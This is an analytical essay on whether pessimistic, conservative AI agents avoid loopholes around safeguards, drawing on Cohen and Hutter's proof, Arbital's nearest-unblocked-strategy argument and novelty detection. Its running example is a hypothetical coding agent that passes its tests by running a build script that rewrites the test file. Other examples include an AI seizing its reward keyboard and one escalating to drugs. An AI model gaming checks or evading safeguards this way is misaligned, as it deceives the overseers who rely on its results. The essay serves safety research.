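# Do Loopholes Around AI Safeguards Lie Outside Familiar Experience?

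## The argument that unfamiliarity protects safeguards

A safeguard is a rule, barrier or check meant to stop an AI from doing certain things, and a loophole is a course of action that defeats a safeguard's purpose without triggering it. AI systems that pursue goals may find loopholes in the restrictions people place on them, which is a long-standing problem. Researchers have proposed conservatism as a remedy, meaning any design that makes an AI system prefer actions resembling past or approved ones. They hope that most loopholes will be unfamiliar, so that an AI with a strong enough aversion to unfamiliar actions will avoid them, or at least ask somebody first. This reasoning holds only if loopholes are unfamiliar to the AI that finds them.

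### Why a maximizer takes the loophole

The standard theory of rational choice ranks acts by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines this as EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o), the sum of the utilities of each possible outcome o, weighted by its probability given the act A. An expected-value maximizer with no conservatism calculates this sum for every option it can think of and picks the highest. A safeguard can affect the choice by removing an option or penalizing it. A loophole is by definition neither removed nor penalized, so its score depends on the goal alone. If that score is even slightly higher than the best permitted option's, a maximizer with no malice or wish to break rules will still take the loophole.

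Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to make a program pass its tests but forbids it to edit the test file. The ban is meant to ensure that a program that passes the tests works. But the project's routine build script, a sequence of commands that assembles the software, also regenerates the test file from the program's current output. Once the script has run, the tests match what the faulty program does, so the program passes even though the agent has not edited the file.

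Suppose a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0. Repairing the program honestly is difficult, and the agent gives it an expected value of 0.60. Overwriting the test file directly has an expected value of 0.90 minus a penalty of 1 for breaking the rule, for a total of −0.10. Running the build script has an expected value of 0.90 with no penalty. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore runs the script, since its expected value is 0.30 higher than that of honest repair.

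Omohundro (2008) described the same pattern for restrictions inside the agent itself. He imagined a system whose designers had given it a "revulsion" to changing its own code. The system would still have a motive to get the benefits of such changes without setting off the revulsion, for instance by building other systems that are improved versions of itself. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, traces the problem to the search for plans. An agent that looks in general for ways to fetch the coffee will by default, if it is clever enough, also look for ways to avoid being shut down before the coffee arrives. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that adding prohibitions helps less than one would like, because the search tends to settle on a plan very similar to the one they block.

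### The pessimist's argument

Pessimism is one way to get conservatism. A pessimistic agent values each option at a low or worst-case estimate, which falls as its uncertainty grows. The case for expecting such an agent to respect its safeguards has four premises:

1. Loopholes are unlike the agent's past experience.
2. The agent is uncertain about whatever is unlike its past experience.
3. Uncertainty lowers the agent's estimate of an option's value.
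4. If the estimate is low, the agent does not take the option, or asks a human first.

It follows that the agent does not take loopholes, or asks before it does. This is attractive because nobody has to list the loopholes in advance. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) start from the observation that designers could hard-code an agent to avoid all bad outcomes if they could define the full set, but in a complex environment they cannot. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under stated assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event. A programmer who did not know that the build script touches the test file could hardly have banned the script, but a pessimistic agent might still avoid running it.

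*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post explaining the design, offers an intuition for why unfamiliarity should produce uncertainty. An advanced agent running on a computer in Oxford might hold two hypotheses about its reward. One is that reward depends on how satisfied the human operators are, and the other is that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. Both hypotheses predict the same reward for ordinary work, because satisfied operators press the right keys. They predict different rewards for a plan to seize control of the keyboard, which is excellent under the keyboard hypothesis and terrible under the satisfaction hypothesis. An agent that judges plans by the worst case among its plausible hypotheses therefore sticks to ordinary work.

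The coding agent is in a similar position. It may suspect that reward depends on passing tests, or that it depends on the programmer's satisfaction with the program. Honest repair does well under both hypotheses, while regenerating the tests does well under the first but may do badly under the second, as long as the agent has never seen what happens afterward. If it has run the script that regenerates the tests hundreds of times and received reward every time, the hypotheses that predicted trouble have lost most of their weight. The hypotheses then disagree little about the script, so pessimism gives the agent little reason to avoid it.

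Designers must separately build in the step from uncertainty to a low estimate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented under michaelcohen's post, illustrated this with Inverse Reward Design, a technique for inferring what designers meant by the reward they wrote down. When an agent using it meets a "lava" tile of a kind it has never seen, the technique infers only that the tile's reward is uncertain. The expected reward is still zero, so an agent that simply maximizes expected reward would walk across. Designers must add risk-averse planning to keep the agent off the lava.

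There are several ways to add it. Cohen and Hutter's agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a set level, say 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let the agent believe that rewards could fall as low as some large negative number, although the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, such an agent believes it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. When its predicted value drops below a fixed threshold, a mentor, which is a trusted human or policy, chooses in its place.

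Designers write the agent's decision rule, so they can ensure that uncertainty lowers the estimate and that a low estimate stops the agent. The argument also assumes that loopholes are unlike past experience and that the agent will be uncertain about anything unlike its experience. These two premises are the ones in question, and designers cannot guarantee them through the rule because they depend on the world and on what the agent has learned from it.

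### What the numbers require

A rule simpler than either published one can show how much depends on them. Under this rule, the agent scores each option at its mean estimate minus two standard deviations. The standard deviation, or spread, measures how far the agent's plausible estimates scatter around their mean.

| Option | Mean | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
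| Build script, consequences unfamiliar | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Build script, consequences familiar | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Honest repair of a harder program | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

With a spread of 0.25, the loophole scores 0.40 against 0.56 for honest repair, and the agent refuses it. With a spread of 0.05, it scores 0.80 and the agent takes it. In both cases the script wipes out the same tests and cheats the same programmer. Only the agent's uncertainty about the result differs, and its choice switches at a spread of 0.17. Pessimism penalizes uncertainty but has no term for whether an act defeats a safeguard, so it protects the test file only as long as the agent is unsure enough about the result of evading the tests.

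Unfamiliarity is not sufficient to protect a safeguard either. Suppose the program is so badly broken that honest repair has a mean of only 0.30, which gives a score of 0.26. The unfamiliar loophole still scores 0.40, so the agent now chooses it. A pessimistic agent of this kind compares its options with each other, so it will choose a doubtful loophole if the honest attempt looks even worse. This is awkward because agents have the most reason to look for loopholes when tasks are hard.

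Letting the agent consult the programmer whenever its best score is below 0.50 fixes that fault. On the badly broken program the best score is 0.40, so the agent asks, and the programmer can tell it to leave the script alone. The rule doesn't help with the familiar loophole, because its score of 0.80 is above the threshold and so the agent doesn't ask.

Greater pessimism might rescue the argument, but the agent would have to subtract ten standard deviations before honest repair even tied with the familiar loophole, at 0.40 each. A better but less certain honest repair, with a mean of 0.80 and a spread of 0.08, would then score zero. Under the original rule it scores 0.64, and the agent adopts it if the loophole is unavailable. Designers of pessimistic agents admit this drawback. michaelcohen wrote that it was not clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could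 be confident of its safety. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it.

The loophole's mean value stays at 0.90 throughout. Yudkowsky is more ambitious in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, where he argues that designers should first ask, for any safety measure, how to build an agent with no incentive to interfere with it. Such a coding agent would expect no gain from regenerating the tests, however well it understood the script. The pessimistic agent does expect a gain but discounts it, and the discount shrinks as the agent learns.

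### Who relies on the premise

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* states the hope most clearly. A conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy the ingredients from a shop and cook them, rather than design nanomachinery to assemble one. It would do so because burritos usually come about that way, or because the plan resembles ones the user has approved before. Suppose that an AI has an impact measure, a penalty meant to discourage large side effects, and that a flaw in the measure permits a plan to turn all matter within reach into pink-painted cars. Some steps of that plan, such as taking stars apart for more cars and paint, are likely to be non-conservative, so the AI would not carry them out automatically. It might instead flag them and ask the user.

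This vivid example is a very easy case. Nobody has ever dismantled a star, so any sensible measure of resemblance to past plans would catch the attempt. Running the build script looks much more like shopping for ingredients than that does. The example shows that conservatism could stop a loophole that requires an outlandish step, but it gives no reason to think that loopholes generally require one. Arbital itself warns that strong optimization might find loopholes in the definition of "conservative", and that even a simple, narrow concept could admit some dangerous instances.

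Shah wrote more broadly that arguments for AI risk usually depend on some moment when a system behaves badly and surprisingly in "a new situation that we haven't seen before". His example was the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. If so, one could reduce the risk by detecting new situations and having the system do something known to be safe in them. He thought people underrated the point that, in some sense, avoiding the worst outcomes may require only that AI systems do nothing crazy and high-impact in new situations.

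This argument has considerable merit, but it is a hedged observation about what arguments for catastrophe usually look like, not a survey of how AI systems get around safeguards. Shah was also not thinking of events like a system cheating on a small scale with a test file. He had doubts about the remedy too. He was not sure that any method that ignores the content of human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

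The premise still appears in recent work. Ebtekar and Cohen observe that reinforcement learners, systems that learn by pursuing reward, can earn high reward through "novel unintended strategies", and they treat novelty as a sign of danger. Their safety guarantee therefore concerns events that have not yet happened, and does not protect against unintended strategies with plenty of precedent.

### A worry and a brake

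The idea that danger lies in new situations has been a source of worry for longer than it has been a source of reassurance. Training cannot cover everything, so a deployed system will sooner or later meet something it was not prepared for. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably encounter novel scenarios once deployed, and that models often behave unpredictably when they do. They propose that agents should recognize when a situation is unfamiliar and ask a mentor for help, much as a surgical AI might hand over to a human doctor when an operation becomes tricky. The agent would then use the same unfamiliarity that makes it unreliable as a signal to stop.

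Not every reason for the worry is a reason to trust the brake. The worry is justified if some dangerous situations are new, but the brake protects safeguards only if nearly all the loopholes that matter are new and the agent can tell that they are. A thousand accidents in unfamiliar conditions would strongly support the worry, but they would not show how many loopholes consist of things the agent does every day.

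Whether a situation is unfamiliar also depends on whose experience counts. Shah's "we" refers to the people watching, and a situation that is new to them may not be new to the agent. For example, a programmer who finds a test file rewritten has never seen this happen, even though the agent has run that script every morning for a year.

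## What it means for an action to be unfamiliar

People who consult the same record of experience can still disagree about whether an action is new, because "new" has at least six meanings that matter for cautious AI. An action can be new in one sense and routine in another, so the claim that loopholes are unfamiliar means little until someone specifies the sense.

### Six senses of "unfamiliar"

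Let N(s, a) be the number of earlier steps in the record at which the agent, or a mentor it was watching, took action a in state s. The action is untried in that state if N(s, a) = 0. Cohen and Hutter describe a simple safety rule under which an agent takes only actions it has already seen its mentor take in the current state. They think the rule may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. But a complex environment hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so almost every action in it would be untried. If the environment also changes over time, an action that was safe in one state last month may not be safe in the same state today.

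An action is improbable if a reference policy, often a model of what humans would do, would seldom choose it. A policy gives each available action a probability based on the history so far. In symbols, an action a is improbable after history h if π(a | h) < ε, where π is the reference policy and the designers choose the cut-off ε. Unlike a simple count, a model can give a probability to an action even in a state that nobody has met before. In the extreme case, the agent avoids only actions that the reference policy would never choose.

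A sequence of actions is unvisited if the record contains no earlier run of the same actions in the same order, and a situation is unvisited if no earlier step led to it. Each action along the way may still be routine. For example, a driver who makes only ordinary left and right turns may end up on a street she has never seen.

An event is unprecedented if it has never happened before in the agent's history. Cohen and Hutter define an event as any set of possible histories that each end in an action. The event happens when the agent's actual history, including the current action, belongs to the set. The event "the agent's total spending passes £1,000" could be unprecedented even if no single purchase looks unusual.

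The result of an action is disputed if the models that the agent still finds plausible make different predictions about it. This is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Designers can measure it by the spread of the models' estimates and call a result disputed when the spread exceeds some limit. An untried action may have an undisputed result, because the models may all predict the same thing.

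Finally, an action is unvetted if no human with the authority to do so has examined and approved it, no matter how often the agent has acted that way.

### The build script under each sense

Suppose the coding agent has run the build script and then the tests every morning for a year, as the programmers do. The program worked on each of those mornings, and nobody noticed that the script rewrites the test file. Today the program is faulty, and running the script would hide the fault. The middle column of the table gives the verdict for this case. The last column gives the verdict for the same case, except that on some past mornings the program was faulty but passed its tests anyway, and the agent received its reward.

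| What the designers ask | All past programs worked | Some faulty programs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent run the script after a change to the code? | Familiar | Familiar |
| Would programmers be likely to run it now? | Familiar | Familiar |
| Has the agent built and then tested before? | Familiar | Familiar |
| Has a build ever left tests that match a fault? | New | Familiar |
| Has the event "the agent builds a faulty program" happened? | New | Familiar |
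| Do plausible models disagree about the reward? | New | Mostly familiar |
| Has anyone approved the script knowing what it does to the tests? | New | New |

When all the past programs worked, the script is familiar if judged by the agent's own behaviour, but new if judged by the results of that behaviour or by what people know about it. A novelty detector that checks commands will therefore miss the loophole, while one that checks the resulting situations may catch it.

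The agent can learn only from faulty programs whether its reward depends on passing the tests or on the program working. Both models of the reward make the same prediction when a working program passes, so a thousand mornings of working programs passing do not reduce the difference between their predictions for today.

In the last column, the script is new only in the sense that nobody has approved it. The other kinds of novelty can fade with experience without anyone deciding that they should, but an action stays unvetted until a person looks at it. However, people sometimes approve things they do not understand. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor could be trusted never to carry it out by accident. A programmer would almost certainly say yes if the agent asked permission to run the build script.

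An input to a trained neural network can also be unfamiliar in one sense but not another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined methods for spotting out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the data a network trained on. Some of these methods measure how far an image's features, the network's internal description of it, lie from those of the training images. Others measure how unsure the network is about which label to give. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane has features that separate the two.

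In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance-based detector of unfamiliar inputs scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. They argue that methods designed to represent epistemic uncertainty, such as comparing several networks, do not remove the problem.

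These experiments concern image classifiers, and a pessimistic agent has a somewhat different task. It needs to know whether it can predict its reward, not whether its situation comes from a new distribution, so uncertainty might be more useful to it than it is for detecting unfamiliar images. But the results are evidence against assuming that an input is familiar because a network is confident about it.

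### Resemblance depends on description

Many of the verdicts in the table would change if the designers described the action differently. If a state is the entire contents of the disk, the agent has never run the script in today's state. But it has never done anything else in that state either, so an honest repair is just as new. The verdict also depends on how the designers define an event. "The test file changes although nobody has edited it" has happened every morning, while an event that contains only today's exact history has never happened before, whatever the agent does next.

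An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman gives reason to doubt that a neutral description could settle whether an action is unfamiliar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two claims imply different colors for the first emerald that someone examines after t.

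The same is easy to do with software. An act is a "bruild" if it builds a working program before noon today, or if it makes the tests match a faulty program after noon. Every build on record is a bruild. Making the tests match a faulty program this afternoon would also be a bruild, but building a working program this afternoon would not. If designers judged resemblance by whether acts were bruilds, this afternoon's evasion would count as perfectly familiar.

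Someone who starts with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, must mention a time t to define "green", so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Goodman favoured "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. The philosopher Quine (1969) attributed the intuitive preference for "green" to similarity, since two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones would be if only one were green. He added that the general notion of similarity has a "dubious scientific standing".

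Entrenchment rules out bruilds but does little to protect the test file. "Running the build script" is a thoroughly entrenched description, and the loophole is routine when described that way. It would look new if commands were classified by whether they make tests match a program's faults, but hardly anyone has had reason to classify them like that.

Counting shared features does not give a neutral measure either. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" shows that every pair of different things shares the same number of predicates, or descriptions, if every possible predicate counts. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, explains the absurd consequence that an ugly duckling resembles a swan just as much as two swans resemble each other.

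Three acts are enough to show how this works: yesterday's build of a working program (B), today's honest repair (R) and today's evasion (E). If every possible grouping of them counts as a property, B and E share two properties, {B, E} and {B, R, E}. B and R also share two, {B, R} and {B, R, E}. In both pairs, each act also has two properties that the other lacks, so the pair shares two of the six properties that at least one of them has. By this count, the evasion resembles yesterday's build exactly as much as the honest repair does.

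Blumson considers avoiding the theorem's conclusion by recognizing fewer properties. Some of the restricted lists he examines still make every pair of things one-third alike, and others are so short that no two things have anything in common. He prefers to give properties different weights. Philosophers disagree about whether these weights reflect how natural a property is or how important it is to somebody, but without weights there is no useful measure of resemblance. The initial probabilities that Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns to its models of the world play a similar role.

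More exact statistics would not remove the need to choose how to describe the data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) considers a detector that knows the true probability density of its data and flags points where the density is low. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides equally likely to be any length up to one metre. By length, tiles with sides of 0.1 and 0.9 metres have the same density, which is 1. By area, the density for a tile of side x is 1/(2x), or 5 for the small tile and about 0.56 for the large one. The large tile now looks nine times less normal than the small one, although length and area carry the same information.

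Le Lan and Dinh show that describing the same points in a suitably different way can even reverse their ranking from most to least ordinary. Their argument applies to continuous quantities. If an agent picks from a fixed list of commands, renaming the commands doesn't change their probabilities, though the designers must still decide what counts as one command.

Designers also have to decide what kind of difference to look for. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes semantic shift, in which a new category appears, from covariate shift, in which the category stays the same but other features change. A bicycle would be a semantic shift for a system that has no concept of bicycles. According to the paper, benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection do not specify which type of shift they are meant to capture. Today's run of the build script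 could be a covariate shift, with the same command run on different files, or a semantic shift, as the first instance of a new category, "hiding a fault".

Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of features matters. When they kept only the features most useful for spotting a particular set of unfamiliar images, a distance-based detector improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set made the detector worse at spotting others. Engineers would have needed examples of the unfamiliar images they wanted to detect in order to choose the right features.

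This weakens one of the main attractions of pessimism, that nobody has to list the loopholes in advance. Choosing features is still easier than listing loopholes, since a designer who decides that it matters where test results come from has covered many evasions she has never imagined. But she has to think of that feature or use a training process that happens to find it.

### Narrow concepts and poisoned burritos

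Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes a way to make the choice. Suppose a teacher tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. Narrower concepts fit too. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes nine numbers, "primes from 3 to 19" includes seven, and a list of just the teacher's instances includes four.

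Arbital's goal is a concept that is simple but admits as little as possible. The bare list is narrow but not simple, and it could never admit anything new. The other two concepts both fit the teacher's answers, but they disagree about whether 9 is a familiar sort of number. A learner that strongly prefers narrow concepts will choose the primes, but only if "prime" is simple enough in its own vocabulary. Goodman's problem therefore recurs, because a concept's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to express it.

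The burrito problem applies the same idea to actions. Designers want an AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat, so they show it five burritos as positive examples and five other things as negative examples. A rule that allowed only exact molecular matches to the five burritos would forbid a sixth, but a loose rule might allow one that contains botulinum toxin. If the designers added a poisoned burrito to the negative examples, the AI might learn to avoid that poison but still use ricin or radioactive iodine. According to Arbital, a narrow concept might spare the designers from listing poisons, since the positive examples happen not to contain any.

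Appearances are not enough to tell whether an action is unfamiliar. Two burritos can produce identical images even if one is poisonous, so Arbital argues that the AI should base its concept on the causes of what it sees. Similarly, a report that every test has passed looks the same whether the program works or the build script has copied the program's faulty output into the tests. An agent could notice that these passes came about in a new way if it compared the causes of the reports and not just the reports, provided that its model of the world keeps track of where the tests come from.

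Familiar causes do not guarantee a good result, however. Arbital describes an AI that learns to produce smiles from examples of smiling faces. A conservative version might drug people to make them smile, using only existing drugs, such as heroin, instead of inventing new ones. Heroin is a familiar cause because people have taken it for more than a century. Arbital describes this outcome as closer to the intended goal than turning all available matter into microscopic smiling faces, but not as a solution.

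### Does blocking one option make the next one new?

Loopholes might still tend to be new because of the way an AI finds them, and Arbital's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy is a good place to check. Let X be the option that the designers penalize, and X′ the similar option that the AI's search then settles on.

Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers respond with a penalty of 100 units of utility. It then plans to use cocaine, and after that to research a drug not on the prohibited list. Its later plans include building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to do it, and advertising the drug. After the programmers penalize all of these, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage until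 it becomes capable enough to think of altering human brains directly.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the AI must choose actions for their consequences, or conduct some other search that would favour X′ for the same reason it favoured X. Second, the domain must be too rich for the designers to be sure they have described all of X's neighbours. In tic-tac-toe, they could forbid the central square and know that no other square is almost the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is rich too, but a chess program can identify a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of success.

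The coding agent meets all three. It maximizes expected value, a software project offers many ways to change a file, and the programmer could not write down a complete definition of "the program works". We would therefore expect its loophole to be close to the blocked option of overwriting the test file. This does not establish how close the loophole is to behaviour the programmer approves of.

Distances can sometimes settle that question. Suppose a single measure of distance captures every kind of resemblance, and the blocked option lies 10 units from the nearest approved action. A loophole 1 unit from the blocked option must then be at least 9 units from any approved action. This is a reasonable argument for conservatism when a prohibition covers something outlandish, because similar acts will be outlandish too. But many prohibitions cover acts that are close to permitted ones. Programmers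 routinely edit files, for example, and the test file is one that the agent must leave alone. If the blocked option is only 2 units from the nearest approved action, a loophole 1 unit from the blocked option could be anywhere from 1 to 3 units from approved behaviour.

X′ needs to resemble X in what it achieves, but a conservative agent may judge resemblance by how people usually do things, so a single measure may not capture both. Running the build script achieves the same result as overwriting the test file, which the rule forbids, yet the programmers run the script every morning. In Arbital's story, the search turns up substitutes that are ordinary for an organization, such as paying people and buying advertisements, and others that would be much stranger, such as researching a new drug or altering brains.

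Two features of the story do support the idea that loopholes are new. The AI gains new options whenever it becomes more capable, and it probably will not have tried an option it has only just become able to conceive. The programmers also penalize every bad plan they notice, so the surviving loopholes will mostly be ones they have not examined. But this is only weak evidence that those loopholes are untried or improbable, since people often leave things unexamined because they are routine.

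Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital's page. He largely agreed with the argument but read it as a reason to reject certain designs, such as an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought people were unlikely ever to build systems that maximize one thing and use an ad hoc penalty to rule out some bad solutions, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable people to work on designs that are workable or that fail for subtler reasons.

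The article's editor answered that the disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Christiano preferred an agent guided by approval, but the editor expected that such agents would also end up maximizing once fully specified. If Christiano is right, sensible designers will meet fewer nearest-unblocked loopholes, but those that remain could still consist of routine actions.

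Arbital concludes from the argument that designers should prefer whitelisting to blacklisting. A blacklist permits every action except those listed, while a whitelist permits only those listed. Suppose an AI can conceive of 1,000 strategies, 50 of them harmful, and the designers blacklist 45 of the harmful ones, leaving five permitted. If the AI later conceives of 10,000 strategies and the same proportion are harmful, the original blacklist permits 455 harmful ones. A whitelist of 200 strategies that includes two harmful ones by mistake still permits only those two.

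The whitelist also forbids 9,302 harmless strategies, which is a considerable drawback. Its advantage is that when designers overlook something, the AI usually becomes less useful instead of more dangerous. But almost any programmer's whitelist would include "run the build script". To close the loophole, the entry would have to say something like "run the build script as long as the tests stay the same", and a programmer who thought to add that condition would already have a fair idea of the danger.

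Arbital suggests a remedy that might require less foresight. The AI could treat an action as exceptional if it were the only conservative option with some special property that the AI was searching for. For example, the build script may be the only one of hundreds of routine commands that makes a faulty program pass its tests, which would make it exceptional no matter how often the agent had run it. Arbital warns that the idea may run into odd problems of self-reference, because any event an AI plans is special at least in having been planned by the AI.

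Whether an action is a loophole depends on what the designers intend, while whether it is familiar depends on the agent's record of experience. Some programmers keep tests that simply record a program's latest output, and they regenerate these tests whenever they change the program on purpose. If the programmer works this way and wants the new output recorded, running the script is not a loophole, even though the agent's experience is the same as before. If she wants the tests left alone, running the script is just as much a loophole when the agent has no experience of it as it would be after a year of daily use. Because the definitions do not connect loopholes with unfamiliarity, anyone who says that loopholes are unfamiliar has to argue for the link.

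## A proof that a pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's result about unprecedented events applies to any event that a computer could recognize within certain limits of time and memory, so it doesn't require a definition of a loophole. If exploiting a loophole means causing such an event for the first time, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not exploit it. The proof is fairly short and shows how pessimistic the agent must be to probably avoid a given event.

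### How the agent chooses

The agent begins with a set of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the world responds to it. Given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, a world-model assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. The set may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. The agent gives each model ν a weight w(ν), the probability it assigns to ν being the true world, and the weights add up to 1. After every step it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Cohen and Hutter assume that the set contains the true world, μ, but not that the world ever returns to an earlier state or that the agent can undo its mistakes.

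The agent follows the policy with the best worst case among its top models, which it collects in order of weight until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set. A policy's value in a model is the future reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. In symbols:

π^β = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν), where ν ranges over the top models.

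Suppose the coding agent has only four world-models, with these invented numbers.

| World-model | Weight | Value of honest repair | Value of running the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on passing today's tests | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Reward depends on passing today's tests and some later ones | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Reward depends on the programmer's satisfaction | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
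| Reward stops for ever after any change to the project | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If β is 0.80, the agent considers only the first two models, because their weights add up to 0.85. The script's worst case is 0.70 and honest repair's is 0.55, so the agent runs the script. If β is 0.95, the agent also considers the third model, the script's worst case falls to 0.10, and the agent repairs the program. If β is 0.98, the agent considers the fourth model too. Both worst cases are now 0, so the agent asks its mentor what to do. The agent chooses honest repair only when β is from 0.85 up to just under 0.97.

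The agent asks the mentor when every policy has a worst case of 0, or when the mentor might do much better than the agent. To check the second condition, the agent keeps a second weighted set, of mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct. It asks the mentor if this figure exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. With β at 0.95, the agent's worst-case value is 0.55. If the mentor's figure is 0.80, the agent asks when the margin is below 0.25. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter mention, the agent asks one time in eight.

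### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent does not stay dependent on its mentor for ever, even though pessimism discourages it from exploring. For any β, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero (Corollary 6). The probability that the agent asks for help also falls towards zero (Corollary 7). Roughly, if the mentor's policy kept looking better, the agent would keep asking for help and would see the results. Its top models would come to predict those results accurately, and it could then adopt the mentor's policy itself.

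The agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, for an average of 3/4. Cohen and Hutter show that in the long run the agent picks heads more than half the time, for any value of β. This example shows that even an extremely pessimistic agent would not become indistinguishable from its mentor, a possibility they had wondered about.

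Both corollaries are limit results, so they do not bound how long the agent takes to do as well as the mentor. They also compare the two policies from the agent's current position. An agent that has already ruined its prospects satisfies Corollary 6 if the mentor could do no better from the same position. Cohen and Hutter point out that stronger guarantees, comparing the agent with one that had behaved well from the start, are impossible in general because some worlds contain traps.

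### A world in which the reward stops

The main safety result, Theorem 11, puts a limit on the risk that the agent ever causes an event E that has never happened before:

P(the agent is the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

The numerator, 1 − β, is roughly the share of the agent's beliefs that it may ignore. In the denominator, w(μ) is the weight the agent initially gives to the true world. The remaining term, c_E, comes from an imaginary world.

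This world, μ_E, is identical to the true world μ until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. A program can simulate μ_E by simulating μ and checking at every step whether E has happened. If the check is quick enough, μ_E is in the agent's set of models and has some positive weight. The ratio of its weight to that of the true world, w(μ_E)/w(μ), is c_E. An event that is simple to describe normally has a larger c_E than an intricate one.

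Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent sees. The evidence therefore changes their weights by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at c_E. No amount of experience without E can rule out μ_E, the world in which E ends all reward.

If the weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − β, all the other models together weigh less than β, so the agent's top set must include μ_E. Any policy that would cause E at the next step has value 0 in μ_E, so its worst case is 0. If some other policy has a worst case above 0, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. Either way, the agent does not cause E on its own initiative.

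This can go wrong only if the weight of μ_E drops to 1 − β or below, which means the true world's weight has dropped to (1 − β)/c_E or below. A run of misleading evidence could cause this, but it is unlikely to. Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result on fair bets, implies that the chance of the true world's weight ever falling to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If the chance were higher, one could make money on average by buying a fair bet and selling it once its price had risen k-fold. Setting k = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the bound in the theorem.

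Corollary 14 shows that, with at least the same probability, an unprecedented E is not "instrumentally useful" to the agent, because no policy that causes E has any pessimistic value at the moment of causing it. The simple rule with standard deviations only discounted the gain, so this result is closer to Yudkowsky's ideal of an agent with no incentive to interfere. However, the agent lacks this incentive only as long as E has no precedent.

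### The price of an intricate event

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on the true world and the designers tolerate a 1 per cent risk that the agent causes E first. Suppose also that each extra bit needed to describe a world halves its weight, so an event that adds 10 bits has a c_E of 2^−10, or 1/1,024.

| Extra bits to describe E | c_E | Largest allowable 1 − β |
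|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 4.9 × 10^−6 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 4.8 × 10^−9 |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10^−10 | 4.7 × 10^−12 |

For the 10-bit event, β has to be about 0.999995. For an agent that is 95 per cent pessimistic, the formula gives a bound of about 102, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The agent might still avoid the event, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

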